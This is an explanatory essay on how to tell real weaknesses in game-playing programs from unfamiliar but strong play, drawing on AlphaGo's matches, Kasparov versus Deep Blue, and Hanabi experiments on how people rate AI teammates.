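# Telling real weakness from unfamiliar but effective strategy in game-playing AI

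## What it means for a game-playing program to be weak

Researchers have used game-playing programs to measure progress in artificial intelligence since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote one that learned to evaluate checkers positions by playing against itself (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, *Student of Games*, 2021). In chess, Go and several other games, the best programs are now stronger than any human. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, said before a match in July 2026 that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). Strong players still find moves in the programs' games that they would call mistakes. Some of them are, but others are good moves that human players had missed.

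The best-known disputed move comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, then one of the very top professionals. In Go two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. At move 37 of the second game AlphaGo put a stone where, in the commentators' almost unanimous opinion, no human would have put it. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, Google DeepMind (2026) recalled ten years later, but a hundred or so moves on the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. (DeepMind is hardly a neutral judge of its own program, but AlphaGo did win the game, and the match by four to one.)

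Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, but a terrible move can be just as rare. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the estimate came from the part of AlphaGo that imitates strong human players, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was.

A commentator who condemns such a move may be raising a false alarm, which means calling a move or habit weak when it does the program no harm or helps it. The opposite error is a missed weakness, which means accepting a real mistake as sound or deep play. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, since a judge who was wrong about move 37 will be slower to condemn the next odd move, even if it is bad. In the fifth game AlphaGo made an early move that seemed wrong, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether it was an error or a good new idea. AlphaGo won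 that game too, but the win is weak evidence that the move was good, because a player can win despite an error.

### How a program arrives at a move

In principle, a program could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, assume each side plays its best move, and work backward to evaluate the current position. This is called minimax search, and it works for small games. Go allows about 250 choices at each turn over about 150 turns, which by Dean's count makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. In a game this large, a program has to look only part of the way ahead and estimate how the game would end from there.

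AlphaGo's estimates came from two neural networks. The policy network gave each available move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict about 30 million moves by strong human players. After this training, and with no search, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. DeepMind then trained it by self-play, in which it played earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the moves it had chosen more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. After more than a million games, it won 85% of its games against Pachi.

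The value network estimates the chance that the improved policy would beat a copy of itself from a given position. DeepMind had the policy play another 30 million games against itself and trained the network to predict the winner of each game from a single position in it. Ideally the network would estimate the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but no one has data for that. If both copies of the policy misjudge the same kind of position, the network's estimate can be wrong in the same way.

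Estimates of this kind also apply poorly to other players. In his July 2026 match against KataGo, the strongest current Go program, Shin received a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that AI analysis put his win probability at about 99% before the third game. He had lost the first game with the same head start, and after winning the series 2–1 he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that head start.

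During a game, AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations. The policy network suggests moves, and the value network scores the resulting positions. A faster, cruder policy also plays some continuations to the end to give a second estimate. The search focuses mostly on moves that have scored well or that it has barely tried, so AlphaGo can still choose a move that the policy network rates as very improbable.

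This procedure does not reward play for looking human. AlphaGo used human games as a starting point and as a source of moves to consider, but it was rewarded for winning, and its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. When such a program makes an unusual move, it may have found something better than the customary move, or its networks and search may have misjudged the position. The move's strangeness alone does not show which explanation is correct.

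### Three senses of weakness

One sense of weakness is making errors, as judged against perfect play. In a finite game with no chance and no hidden information, every position has a fixed value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, lists chess and Go among the games that have such a minimax solution, although both are far too large to solve in practice. A move is an error if it lowers the position's value for the player who makes it, for instance by turning a won position into a lost one.

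This standard is stricter than ordinary criticism in one way and much more lenient in another. In Go, White usually receives 7.5 extra points, called komi, to make up for Black moving first, and the half point rules out draws. If only winning counts, every position is then either won or lost, so a move either turns a won position into a lost one or does no harm. In a position that is already lost, no move is an error, however silly it looks.

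A second sense is a habit that an opponent can exploit. Here the relevant ideas come from game theory, and they apply to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the best worst-case result, which is the value of the game. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. For a strategy x in a game of value v, the definition in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) comes to:

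exploitability(x) = v − (the payoff of x against its worst possible opponent)

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Schmid and colleagues call it perfect defence because, on average, it does not lose to any opponent. Computing an exact best response is infeasible in large games, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes, so researchers train approximations instead.

In the third, more practical sense, a habit is weak if it loses against the opponents that the program actually meets, so the verdict depends on who they are. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, imagines a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has played rock 100 times in a row. An equilibrium player keeps choosing at random and gains nothing from the pattern. What Billings calls a maximal player switches to paper to take advantage of it, accepting a small risk that the opponent has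 been setting a trap. Switching makes the maximal player exploitable, which the equilibrium player is not.

Shin told reporters after the match that KataGo's weakness seems to be that it is "too perfect" and does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A program that starts two stones down probably needs its opponent to err, and perfect-play values do not show which of several losing moves is most likely to cause a mistake. It is less clear whether KataGo really has this weakness. In the first game, after Shin's estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, he made a critical error in a corner and KataGo came back to win.

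### Winning against winning by more

Many disputes about weakness are about what the player should maximise. Suppose a Go player must choose between two moves. The safe move wins by 1 point 98% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The greedy move wins by 15 points 92% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The safe move is better for maximising the chance of winning, but the greedy move has the higher average margin.

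| Move | Win probability | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98% | 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88 points |
| Greedy | 92% | 0.92 × 15 − 0.08 × 10 = 13.0 points |

The safe move has a win probability 6 percentage points higher than the greedy move, but its expected margin is about 12 points lower. Go tournaments count wins, so the safe move is right, and an observer who calls it weak because it gains less territory is mistaken. The greedy move would be right if the players had staked money on every point.

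AlphaGo maximised win probability. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) argues that training the same kind of program on the score should make it play worse, because the search averages over outcomes and a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a 9-by-9 board. The score-trained program lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur (one of the paper's authors), although it had held a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly pushed for a bigger lead instead of accepting a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also played networks from SAI, a similar program that learns from wins and losses, and won 48% of games against those rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against those rated about 3,500. The overreaching is what the averaging argument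 predicts, but this was a single training run that stalled early, so the choice of reward may not account for all of the gap.

When win probability is very high or very low, it cannot separate the best move from a mediocre one, as *SAI* (2019) points out. AlphaGo's much-criticised endgame moves fit this description. The same thing happens in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows AlphaZero, another successor of AlphaGo, passing over a move that would have ended the game at once. In one such endgame, every available move had an estimated value above 0.99, which gave the search almost no basis for choosing the quickest win. These moves waste time, but AlphaZero can still win after them.

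The blind spot does more harm when a program is losing. When AlphaGo fell behind in the fourth game against Lee, it began making threats that the opponent could easily refute. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* attributes this to the search, which averages in continuations where the opponent ignores the threat and so gives the threat some chance of working. If the position was already lost, these moves were not errors under perfect play, but they gave up points and later opportunities, which matters against a human who might still make a mistake.

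KataGo's search rewards score as well as winning, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes. The score reward levels off, so an improbable huge gain adds little to the total reward.

### A habit that loses only to some opponents

The second example is a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, the player breaks even on average, as any strategy would. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses with rock (half the time), ties with paper (a quarter) and wins with scissors (a quarter), for an average of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 a round. No opponent can do better than that, and the value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

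Against any other opponent, the player's average payoff per round is a quarter of the difference between the opponent's share of scissors and share of paper. If the people it plays choose scissors 40% of the time and paper 30%, its bias towards rock earns 0.025 a round, where the equilibrium strategy would earn nothing, even though a different opponent could exploit that bias.

Inspecting single throws would not reveal the problem either. Rock is a good choice on any given round, and the equilibrium strategy plays it a third of the time; the weakness is in how often the program plays it. Frequencies matter in poker too, because the players hide their cards. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, and an opponent can exploit a program only by steering it into positions where it makes errors, so errors in positions that no opponent can bring about don't affect its results.

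### Human play as the standard

Since nobody can compute perfect play for Go or chess, people compare programs with strong humans. This comparison is useful partly because generations of players have tested the customary moves against opponents who were trying to refute them. Players also share these customs. Go players, for example, learn standard corner sequences called joseki, so a departure is easy to spot. Finally, a strong player can usually give a reason for a verdict, often in points. Strong players tend to value moves this way, according to *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020).

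Counting points is one place where the standard fails for a program that maximises win probability. In the same paper's illustration, a move that loses one point might lower win probability by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 late in it. Human practice is also a poor guide in positions that humans have rarely tried, and it was tested against human opponents, who may not punish the same moves that a program would.

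The standard for judging a program's moves also changes over time. KataGo opened the second game against Shin with one of the long corner sequences that entered Go from AI play in the past decade, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. A professional in 2015 would have found the sequence unfamiliar. Later in that game, Shin could have connected his stones and waited. He instead cut through a large white group, which offered more territory but a lower win probability by KataGo's calculations, and he won by 4.5 points.

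## What experts said about AI play, and how their verdicts held up

In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, at DeepMind's offices in London and won all five official games. Fan was a 2-dan professional, near the bottom of a scale that runs up to 9. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, so strong players had about six weeks to study the games before AlphaGo faced Lee Sedol in March. Several made public forecasts, which the March match then tested.

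### What players made of the Fan Hui games

Lee put AlphaGo at the top of the amateur ranks and said he could give it a head start of one or two stones. Three leading Chinese professionals rated the program higher. Ke Jie and Mi Yuting thought it was very close to professional level, and Shi Yue thought it was already there.

The most detailed criticism came from Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, whose video review is the subject of SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016). Kim found AlphaGo gentle, patient and slow to fight. He thought its biggest weakness was that it did not understand sente, the initiative a player gains by making moves the opponent has to answer. He also saw strengths, including a choice in the last game that many humans would have been afraid to make.

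Fan praised the program most warmly. Interviewed for Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he compared it to a wall and said that if nobody had told him it was a computer, he might have thought it was a slightly strange but very strong human. Toby Manning, who refereed the match and had expected Fan to win, said he could not tell which player was the computer when he replayed the games. In his experience, other Go programs would make a run of sensible moves and then suddenly "lose the plot".

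In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Kierulf, an amateur 3-dan, combined the professionals' reviews with his own reading of the games. The table shows his forecast alongside those of five others.

| Speaker | Date | Stake in the result | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | February–March 2016 | AlphaGo's next opponent | Top amateur level | Lost the match 4–1 |
| Fan Hui | January 2016 | Had just lost 5–0 | "Very strong and stable" | The match supported him |
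| Myungwan Kim | By 1 February 2016 | None in the match | No chance against Lee without significant improvement | AlphaGo improved and won |
| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation | January 2016 | Promotes the game | 50% for each side | The closest forecast of the six |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, author of the checkers program Chinook | January 2016 | None in the match | Bet on Lee, but AlphaGo might reach the top in a year or two | It took seven weeks |
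| Anders Kierulf | Early 2016 | Makes Go software | Lee to drop one or two games and win the match | Lee won one game |

### Whether the experts misread the games

The forecasts may have failed because the experts underrated the program that beat Fan, or because they judged it correctly but did not foresee how much it would improve by March.

Judging from AlphaGo's games against Fan, professionals estimated that it had a 5% to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a University of Toronto article built around an interview with Chris Maddison of the AlphaGo team. If the games were independent and the chance was 10%, AlphaGo would win a five-game match less than 1% of the time.

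DeepMind (2017) later published ratings for its successive versions: about 3,100 for the one that beat Fan and about 3,700 for the one that beat Lee. These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players predicts how often each will win. For a player with a lead of d points, the expected share of wins is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 600 points, the March version should therefore beat the October version about 97% of the time.

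The same formula can test the professionals' estimate. A 5% to 10% chance per game puts the October version roughly 510 to 380 points below Lee. Adding 600 points for the program's improvement puts it about 90 to 220 points ahead, which means winning 62% to 78% of games, or between three and four out of five. AlphaGo won four, so the professionals' reading of the October games is consistent with the March result, given that improvement.

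This calculation is rough because it uses DeepMind's own ratings and assumes that a rating gap between two programs would be the same against a human. Maddison warned that results against other programs may not measure strength accurately until a program plays a human. Five games are also consistent with a wide range of true strengths. Still, a misreading of the Fan games could explain most of the failure only if the improvement was far smaller than DeepMind reported.

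Lee's verdict is harder to defend than the other professionals'. AlphaGo won all five official games against Fan and three of the five informal games they played at a faster pace. A player who beats a 2-dan professional in eight games out of ten is probably stronger than a top amateur. Lee may have had reasons to sound confident, since he was about to play the program for a million-dollar prize.

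The others mostly misjudged the speed of progress. Schaeffer reasoned from chess, where IBM's machines started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world champion. Kierulf expected the March version of AlphaGo to be "a different beast" and listed ways DeepMind could strengthen it, such as training the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, but he still bet on Lee Sedol. According to Maddison, the DeepMind team was hopeful because of internal tests that outsiders had not seen. Hajin Lee, who gave AlphaGo even chances, said she had heard more about the program than was generally known.

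The March victory is also no evidence that Kim was wrong about the October version's errors, because a stronger version played in March. One of those errors was move 31 of the second game against Fan. Kierulf, following Kim's analysis, described it as a local move that is good in the right circumstances but did not suit that board.

Descriptions of AlphaGo's style became outdated just as quickly. Kim had seen "no fighting" in the October games, and Manning had found the program less aggressive than a human might be. But AlphaGo started a fight early in its first game against Lee, according to the British Go Association's report on all five games, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016).

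### The "slack" moves

During that game Younggil An, an 8-dan professional, called AlphaGo's move 80 "slack", meaning that AlphaGo could have gained more with another move. AlphaGo won, and in *Four More Games* Kierulf wondered whether he could still trust the commentary. He asked whether AlphaGo might already have had a winning position and been removing aji, the latent possibilities that a seemingly settled area still offers the opponent. He said he would love to know more about how AlphaGo had evaluated the move.

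After the second game, Irpan, a researcher who had worked with the same kind of search, described the two possibilities in more detail. When a program gives up points, either the move lowers its win probability and its search failed to detect this, or the move raises its win probability by removing uncertainty. He called the second case consolidation, and advised people to suspect it whenever the program went on to win, especially if it gave up the points in the endgame.

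Consolidation is a reasonable first guess for a program that maximises win probability and ignores margin. But Irpan's advice is too generous as a rule for judging moves, because it would excuse nearly every small error by a player strong enough to win anyway. He also argued that AlphaGo would not have given up the points if it had needed them, but this is true only if AlphaGo had evaluated the position correctly, which the critics doubted.

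Three days later, in game 4, AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 badly and then made a string of moves that lost points. This time, some professionals were reluctant to criticise the program even though it was collapsing. Irpan recorded a journalist's question at the press conference, which described experts who thought the moves made no sense but were not sure they were really mistakes. According to the British Go Association, however, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the team would work out why AlphaGo had made so many mistakes.

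The evidence is better for Game 5, because Fan later annotated it for DeepMind with AlphaGo's own win probabilities beside the moves. About 50 moves in, AlphaGo was trying to save a group of stones, and live commentators had found a line that would put Lee in serious trouble. AlphaGo instead played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that left its group dead. In *Game 5*, Fan asked whether this was another critical blunder, then checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated win probability had barely changed.

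The dead stones turned out to have some use. At move 60 AlphaGo started an operation at the bottom of the board that would have failed earlier. Lee's refutation no longer worked because the dead stones could come back to life in the critical line. AlphaGo's win probability rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68.

If AlphaGo had overlooked the loss of the group, its estimated win probability should have dropped once the stones died. The estimate stayed steady, so an oversight is unlikely. But the estimate does not show that the exchange was best, because it came from the same system that chose the move. Fan thought the exchange was foolish if the aim was to find the best move, and said AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game.

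In Google's account of the game, Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated in English, named a different move in the same fight, move 48, as the apparent mistake. The British Go Association reported that he said a clear mistake in the bottom right corner probably lost only about 5 points. The experts agreed that AlphaGo had made a mistake but disagreed about where, and neither their comments nor AlphaGo's estimates suggest that the error lost the game.

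Professionals can sometimes support such judgements with an argument that does not rely on the program. Early in game 5, Lee appeared to have gained a lot of territory. Nie Weiping, a Chinese professional, checked this impression with tewari, a method of removing matching stones from both sides, or reordering the moves, to see how efficiently the remaining stones work together. After he removed four white and four black stones, Lee's remaining position was cramped. Nie concluded that AlphaGo had judged the opening correctly. Fan pointed out that the reduced position was not exactly equivalent to the real one, and Nie already knew who had won. Still, other players could check his argument on the board.

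### Move 37

Opinion about move 37 of game 2 changed quickly. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Commentators first thought it was a mistake, but the British Go Association's report says it was "apparently" the turning point of the game. Fan called it strange but beautiful. Redmond said after the game that AlphaGo had played innovative and dangerous-looking moves and made them work.

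Lee said that he had never felt he was leading, and that AlphaGo had played a "near-perfect game". Yoo Changhyuk, another 9-dan professional, instead thought that Lee had played safe, reached the endgame and then lost through mistakes made under time pressure. If Yoo was right, AlphaGo's win is only weak evidence that move 37 was strong.

The little that DeepMind disclosed about AlphaGo's estimates doesn't single out move 37 either. Hassabis said AlphaGo's estimate grew more confident in the second half of the game, well after that move, while the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

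The one-in-10,000 estimate measured only how unusual move 37 was, so it does not help judge how good the move was. Maddison gave the same figure for the move professionals called "God's Touch", Lee's move 78 in game 4.

The evidence from the match indicates that move 37 did not lose the game, and strong players who studied the move stopped calling it a mistake. The evidence does not establish whether the move was better than the usual alternatives. Comparing them requires a program stronger than the AlphaGo version that beat Lee, and the accounts from the match contain no such comparison. By October 2017 DeepMind had programs strong enough to make this comparison, rating AlphaGo Master about 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero higher still.

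### Kasparov and the bug in Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, faced the opposite danger in May 1997, when he lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. He won the first game. Deep Blue's position looked lost when it made an odd rook move on its 44th turn, and the game ended immediately afterwards.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, explained the move in Foo's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), a radio report. He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random one. The statistician Nate Silver had already published Campbell's account in a 2012 book, along with the theory that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost his confidence.

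The bug is well attested, since Campbell was in a position to know about it and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in his own machine. It probably did not change the result. In notes from 1997, the grandmaster John Nunn examined a rook check that Deep Blue could have played instead and marked a strong reply for Kasparov.

There is much less evidence of what Kasparov thought of the move. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the move's logic. Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, gives a fuller account, in which Kasparov used his own chess computer and concluded that Deep Blue had been trying to tempt him into a long, losing sequence. Boyd's source is Silver's book, so his account doesn't independently confirm Silver's. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, doesn't either. It repeats that he credited the move to "superior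 intelligence", but it cites Silver and refers to Kasparov in the third person.

Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had called the story ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his later play. The reports from 1997 mostly support Kasparov, though he may have preferred not to admit that a random move had fooled him. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) describe him as exuberant after the first game and say that the machine's play had matched his expectations exactly. In an article for *Time* two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that it was the second game that had left a scar.

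In *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Friedel (2014) reprinted Nunn's notes and invited readers to judge Silver's claim for themselves, without confirming or denying it. His account is useful because he had been on Kasparov's team. Nunn's notes refer to a piece by Friedel about the rook check, so someone close to Kasparov did study the alternative in 1997. This is far from enough to show that Kasparov mistook a random move for a deep one.

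### The move that Kasparov did not believe

Kasparov's reaction to the second game is much better documented. On move 36, Deep Blue could have used its queen to win two pawns. Instead, it exchanged pawns and then placed a bishop where it stopped Kasparov from freeing his pieces. Nunn thought the queen move would have been wrong because it would have given Black considerable counterplay. He noted that most chess programs, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately chose to win the pawns.

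After the third game, Kasparov publicly suggested that humans might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He said he knew how computers played, and that only the world's top players could find the bishop move. He rated the move as highly as anyone did, but he was wrong about what a machine could do. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had prepared as if Deep Blue could not be much better than commercial programs, and his expectation would have been right for those programs.

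They also explained how the program could have found the bishop move. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move but took about 15 over this one. It first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get compensation for the lost material. The bishop move kept Deep Blue's gains without giving him that compensation. Saletan (1997) reported that a printout of the machine's calculations showed Deep Blue had chosen the pawn exchange in a similar way, by looking ahead and finding that its distant consequences were better. Kasparov could not check this at the time because, he complained, IBM still had not given him the complete printouts.

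Later in the same game, Deep Blue did make a serious error. On move 44 it moved its king to the wrong square, which allowed Kasparov to force a draw with endless checks. Kasparov did not see this and resigned on the next move. Analysts on the internet found the draw, and his team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. With a draw in that game and the same results in the others, the match would have ended 3–3.

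Campbell and Greengard, from opposite sides, both blamed the missed draw on excessive respect for the machine. Campbell thought Kasparov had assumed that Deep Blue could not make a mistake that allowed a draw. Greengard said that Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a human, but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". If they were right, this was a clear case of a missed weakness.

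Respect for the machine may have stopped Kasparov from looking for the draw, but a simpler possible explanation is that he looked and missed it. The drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search, and Schaeffer and Plaat suggest that it was too deep for Kasparov too. He had been defending a miserable position for hours, and even after his team told him that a draw existed, he needed five minutes to accept it.

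Later retellings have confused the two games. In a 2012 article for Wired, Finley quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's praise for an "incredibly refined move" that cut out any hint of counterplay, then reported that the move had come from a bug. Seirawan's description fits the strong play in game 2, but Campbell was describing the random move in game 1. A reader of the combined story would conclude that experts had admired a random move, but none of the evidence from 1997 shows that they did.

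### Whether losers are hostile witnesses

Fan, Lee and Kasparov each praised the play of the program that beat them. Fan praised AlphaGo as soon as their match became public. Lee was dismissive of AlphaGo before he played it, but called its play near-perfect after losing two games. Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that its play in game 2 might deserve a Nobel Prize. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that his suspicion that humans had helped the program was perhaps the biggest compliment he could have paid it.

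People with less at stake were often more critical. Kim said that AlphaGo could not beat Lee Sedol without improving, and An called its move slack. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, some of the commentators, audience and press at the Deep Blue match tended to praise Kasparov's play and find flaws in the machine's, and the commentators loved to make fun of its "computer" moves. However, Lee Hyunwook, an 8-dan professional, said that AlphaGo had played almost perfectly in its first three games against Lee Sedol.

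Three famous players are too few to establish a rule, and losers have a reason to praise their opponent as well as to criticize it, since losing to a brilliant opponent is less embarrassing than losing to a mediocre one. Fan's later commentary also appeared under DeepMind's name. The losers did become defensive about why they lost. Fan spoke of fatigue and pressure. Kasparov complained about IBM's control of the playing conditions, but added that he had accepted them and that the fault was his. Lee said at the end of his match that he did not feel AlphaGo was necessarily better than him.

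A loser's account can also shift quickly. On 10 March Lee said he had never felt ahead in game 2. Two days later, after losing game 3, he apologised to the public and said he had missed chances in game 2. Both statements may be sincere, since a player can find chances afterwards that he did not see at the board. But his later remark is better evidence of the game's quality than his earlier description of it as near-perfect, which reflects how the game felt to play.

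An opponent's best evidence about a program is what happened when he tried something against it. In their 1996 match, Kasparov lost the first game to Deep Blue, then studied its play, identified weaknesses and won three of the remaining five games, drawing the other two. For the rematch he prepared a similar approach: play slowly, avoid early confrontations and wait for positional mistakes. He later wrote that this strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 and never again. His knowledge of the 1996 version was sound but out of date, because IBM had since doubled the machine's speed and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on its chess knowledge.

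Lee took a similar approach. Irpan reports that after game 2 he stayed up all night with other professionals, looking for weaknesses in AlphaGo's play. They considered ko fights, which AlphaGo had not yet shown it could handle. In a ko fight, the players take turns capturing and recapturing a single stone and must make threats elsewhere in between. They also planned to build an early lead and keep the position complicated. Lee tried all three ideas in game 3 and lost, but one game is only a weak test of them.

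After game 2, a reporter asked Lee about AlphaGo's weaknesses, and he answered that he obviously hadn't managed to find them. He found one in game 4. According to Fan, Lee drew on that experience in game 5 and again began by taking territory, but this time AlphaGo won.

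## Studies of how people judge machine play

Most people who judged the play of AlphaGo and Deep Blue knew that a machine was playing, and many also knew who had won. In an experiment, researchers can control what the judges know and compare their opinions with a measured result. The most useful such experiments use Hanabi, a card game in which players work as a team and share a score.

### Partners in Hanabi

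In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's hand but not their own. The team builds five piles, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card placed, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint, pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Playing a card that doesn't fit costs the team one of its three lives.

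In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot follows handwritten rules. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, with a training method meant to prepare it for partners it had not trained with. The researchers varied the order of the programs and did not tell participants which one they were playing with.

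Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was the better Hanabi player, although the scores do not support this. With only 29 participants, a modest difference in score could have gone undetected, but an undetected advantage for SmartBot would not explain the responses of the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference that the questionnaire allowed.

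The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play much lower marks than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Participants' ratings of how well the team was playing had a significant but weak correlation with the score (about 0.28), while their ratings of how well the program was playing had no significant correlation with it.

### When an unreadable convention is a real fault

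These opinions could reflect Other-Play's unfamiliarity rather than real weakness, but in a cooperative game it can be fair to complain about a partner's conventions. A chess player benefits when the opponent misreads a plan, whereas a hint in Hanabi works only if the partner understands what it implies, and a misunderstanding hurts the whole team. Some versions of Other-Play, for example, use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a human could learn only by watching the program for a long time.

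Self-play is especially likely to produce private conventions. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together. Siu and colleagues collected average scores from earlier publications, and some of those scores appear below. The test conditions varied, so small differences mean little.

| Program | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
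|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

Intentional AI scores about half as much as Other-Play when each plays with a copy of itself, but the two do about equally well with people. A person who says that a program's hints make no sense may therefore be reporting a real weakness, in the sense that the program does badly with the partners it actually meets. Whether the complaint is right depends on how the program scores with people, and the scores in the 29-person experiment did not show that Other-Play was the worse partner.

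*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight programs. Each participant played four games with one program and four with another, knowing them only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". The correlation between the team's score and the participant's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out a program that moved at random. At that level, the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

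Participants could also press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed "questionable", a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. Of the presses made after the program played a card, 43% followed a card already known not to fit, which costs a life and gains no points. Of those made after a discard, 13% followed the loss of a card known to be playable. A good part of the criticism was therefore sound, but the remaining presses may have followed less obvious errors, reasonable risks that failed, or good moves the participant did not understand. The published percentages do not separate these cases or show how many bad moves participants let pass.

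The 2025 experiment also gives a reason to doubt that people dislike play simply because it was learned. Some of the highest ratings went to programs trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from play without private conventions. Other-Play and SmartBot received similar ratings, whereas participants in 2021 had strongly preferred SmartBot. The difference may come from the participants, since two-thirds of the 2021 group considered themselves experienced, and the novices in that group had also rated the two programs about equally.

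Siu and colleagues suggest training cooperative programs to avoid moves that people would perceive as irrational, or explaining those moves in advance. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. Training a program to avoid such moves would probably make it more popular, but it would also make the program weaker where the unfamiliar move was the better one.

### Looking human and playing well

Some researchers have asked people whether play looks human rather than whether it is good. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, recruited judges online and showed them pairs of short videos from a combat video game. In each video, a character had to run to a target, controlled by a person in one video of the pair and by a program in the other. The judges chose the video in which the character seemed to move more like a human would in the real world. Each judge saw six pairs,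 all involving the same program.

| Program | Judges | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic (receives a simplified description of the scene) | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid (also receives the image) | 50 | 83% |
| Reward-shaping (the hybrid program, retrained to move more naturally) | 92 | 50% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the judges could not tell the reward-shaping program from a person. The researchers made this program by penalising the hybrid program for sudden camera turns, collisions with walls and slow movement, and by letting it turn by smaller angles. After training, all three programs reached the target in about the same time, so the judges were not simply spotting less skilful play.

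Familiarity with action games, or with this game, did not predict a judge's accuracy. Milani and colleagues warn against extending this result to harder tasks, because nearly everyone knows what walking and running look like. They expect experience to help people judge the full game. Judging Go or chess takes knowledge that people don't get from daily life, so the result does not justify giving an amateur's verdict on a Go move the same weight as a professional's.

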